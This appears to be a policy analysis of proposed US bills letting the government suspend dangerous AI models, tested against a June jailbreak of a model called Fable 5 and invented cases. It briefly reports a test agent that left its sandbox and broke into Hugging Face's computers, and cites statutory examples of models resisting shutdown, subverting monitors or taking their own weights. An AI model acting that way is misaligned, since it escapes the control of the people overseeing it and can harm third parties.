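State law has been the more contentious issue. The July FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve general consumer laws and laws protecting minors, including from content that promotes self-harm. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place.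 Rep. Sara Jacobs described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk and make a federal suspension hard to get. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, argued that this would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

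### The June jailbreak under the two bills

The June dispute over Fable 5 concerned a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found and that had caused no known harm. It probably would not have been a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, because nobody had died or lost money and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. The bill would also exclude the jailbreak if the researchers found it during structured testing.

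The answer is less clear if an ordinary user had found the same jailbreak. The bill covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, "including" by acting against the developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. A jailbroken model does things its developer told it not to do, so the government could argue that every serious jailbreak qualifies. The company would reply that the model was doing what its user asked and had no goal of its own. The definition's other examples support the company, since they describe a system subverting its monitors or obtaining its own weights. A court would more likely accept the company's reading, but a drafter could remove the doubt by specifying whether misuse by a person counts.

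The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, but the bill's exclusion for testing does not seem to cover it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the agent had left that environment and entered another company's computers. Explicit wording on such cases would help.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the absence of harm would not have mattered. Commerce would have had to argue that Fable 5, with this flaw, created a material risk of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion or injuring more than 50 people. The published evidence, which consists of a few software weaknesses and one demonstration of an exploit, seems too weak to support that argument. It might still have been enough for a provisional order, especially if the secretary believed that the jailbreak could lead to abilities no other model had. The bill also does not define "cyber weapon", so Anthropic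 could have disputed whether code that demonstrates a weakness is one.

Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models could do the same things. FRONTIER's wording could support or undercut that defense. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and the company could argue that help from a model anyone can use is publicly available. But the bill separately excludes information that people can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that Congress would not want a developer to excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. If other models counted as public sources in the first clause, the limit in the second would have little effect.

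The government therefore has the better reading. Under the company's reading, if every leading model gave the same dangerous help, each developer could point to the others and none would have to stop. The company could still argue that its own model did not "materially contribute" to the harm, which is harder for the government to show when an attacker has seven alternatives. A clearer bill would tell officials to consider what other models can do without making that a complete defense.

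The procedure would have improved on what happened in June in some respects. Commerce would have had to describe the dangerous conduct, state what would end the order, identify any fix that would work, and notify Congress within three days. Anthropic would have known what it had to repair. But the shutdown lasted 19 days and a provisional order can last 45, so Commerce could have imposed and lifted the order without completing a hearing or having a judge review its evidence. It would have had to publish its reasons for lifting the order, but not the order itself. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would have been worse off, because the bill gives the hearing only to the developer and keeps provisional orders out of court.

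### The three test cases

In the invented case of the hosted model that helps with cyberattacks, a FRONTIER order would give officials almost everything they need. The secretary could give the company until Saturday afternoon to fix the fault and then suspend the model. The order could cover all 40 million users and bind the cloud resellers. It would not require a foreign link, and the company could not ask a court to review the evidence that weekend. The main legal uncertainty would be the First Amendment, but the government would have a stronger position on that question than in a suit without a statute, because Congress would have authorized the order. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would probably have to wait until the model itself had caused or taken part in an incident.

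The outcome is reversed for the chatbot that encourages self-harm. FRONTIER would not cover it, because talking a person into suicide is not on the bill's list of dangerous conduct and the bill requires more than 50 casualties from a single incident, whereas these deaths would be separate events. The AI Kill Switch Act could apply once the chatbot's unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths, since it does not require them to occur together. Ten deaths is far too high a threshold for a product that the company could repair in an afternoon, and drafters concerned about this danger would do better to strengthen the FTC's or the states' powers over consumer products.

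For the open-weight model, a FRONTIER order could stop the developer from releasing more copies, because the bill defines deployment to include making a model available for copying. Websites that knew about the order and were acting together with the developer might also have to stop distributing it. The order would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and ran them independently. The Kill Switch Act is aimed at companies that offer a model through an API or a hosted service, so it might cover a large cloud host but probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published the weights.

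### Arguments for a statutory power

Supporters' best evidence comes from June, when Commerce got Fable 5 offline within hours. But Americans lost the model only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A statute would let officials act just as quickly even if a company could sort its users, and it would give the company's lawyers less reason to recommend defiance.

A statute could also help developers know what to expect. The June settlement left no published standard. FRONTIER would require Commerce to publish its final orders and the reasons for them, so developers could learn from earlier cases, though Commerce could redact secrets. The Foundation for American Innovation considers the bill unusually promising. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government set safety standards that models must meet before release. Its emergency power would take effect almost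 immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, so officials might have to use the power for a long time without the standards.

Schiff has argued that Congress already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation was needed to make them compulsory. At present, a company can sell a model unless an official finds a legal reason to stop it. Under his licensing approach, a company that disagreed with the government would have to satisfy the regulator before selling the model.

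Even Anthropic, which had a model shut down in June, accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Its spokesperson said its draft bill follows proposals the company has been making to lawmakers since June, Bot Mutiny reports. The draft's threshold is nearly the same as FRONTIER's, an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company therefore disagrees with FRONTIER's sponsors mainly about who decides and how hard it should be to prove the danger.

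### Arguments against, and whether the safeguards answer them

Opponents worry most about political misuse. Anthropic had been in a public fight with the Pentagon for months before the June order, and an official who disliked a company could use a shutdown power against it more confidently if the law clearly granted that power. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this fear explains Anthropic's draft. In his view, quoted by Hashim, the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to restrain everyone.

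FRONTIER requires written reasons and notice to Congress, and it bans repeating a provisional order without materially different facts. These safeguards would make an abusive order easier to expose, but they would not stop it in time. A company could lose customers to competitors during forty-five days without a product launch, and the secretary could issue a new order against its next model. Requiring a court's approval first would prevent this but could leave a dangerous model online for weeks. A better compromise would let the order take effect at once and require a judge to review it within about a week, with the government showing its evidence in private if necessary. The published provisions of FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act don't do this, although the Kill Switch Act lets the company go to court immediately.

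Officials could also mistake an ordinary security tool for a weapon, or overestimate what a jailbreak unlocks. FRONTIER's hearing is a good safeguard because the company sees the evidence and the government has to defend it, but an error could last 40 days before the hearing officer ruled on it. The company is also entitled to a decision within 14 days on whether to cancel the order, which would help if it could show the mistake quickly. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company's petition would be decided in about a week, but the department could deny it by not responding, so a mistaken official would have no reason to look again.

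A shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model, and the bills give them little protection. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and a company must warn its users after an order. FRONTIER requires a timeline for compliance, which could give a hospital a few days to switch to another system. But Section 8 does not require the secretary to weigh the harm to users. Anthropic's draft requires the court to consider that harm, but Calvin objected that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model online. A fair rule would require weighing both harms, and would require the secretary to explain why reverting to an earlier version of the model or limiting access to vetted users would not be enough.

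The last objection is that users will move to models the government cannot switch off. FRONTIER covers any developer operating in US commerce, so as written it could reach a foreign company that sells access to Americans. But no order can remove an open-weight model from people's computers. If such a model already had the same dangerous abilities, suspending the American one would punish its developer and protect almost nobody. If it did not, a suspension might give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems. The government would need to know which was true, and it could not test every rival model in a weekend. Congress could allow a provisional order without that comparison but require the comparison before a final order, when Commerce would have had several weeks to make it.
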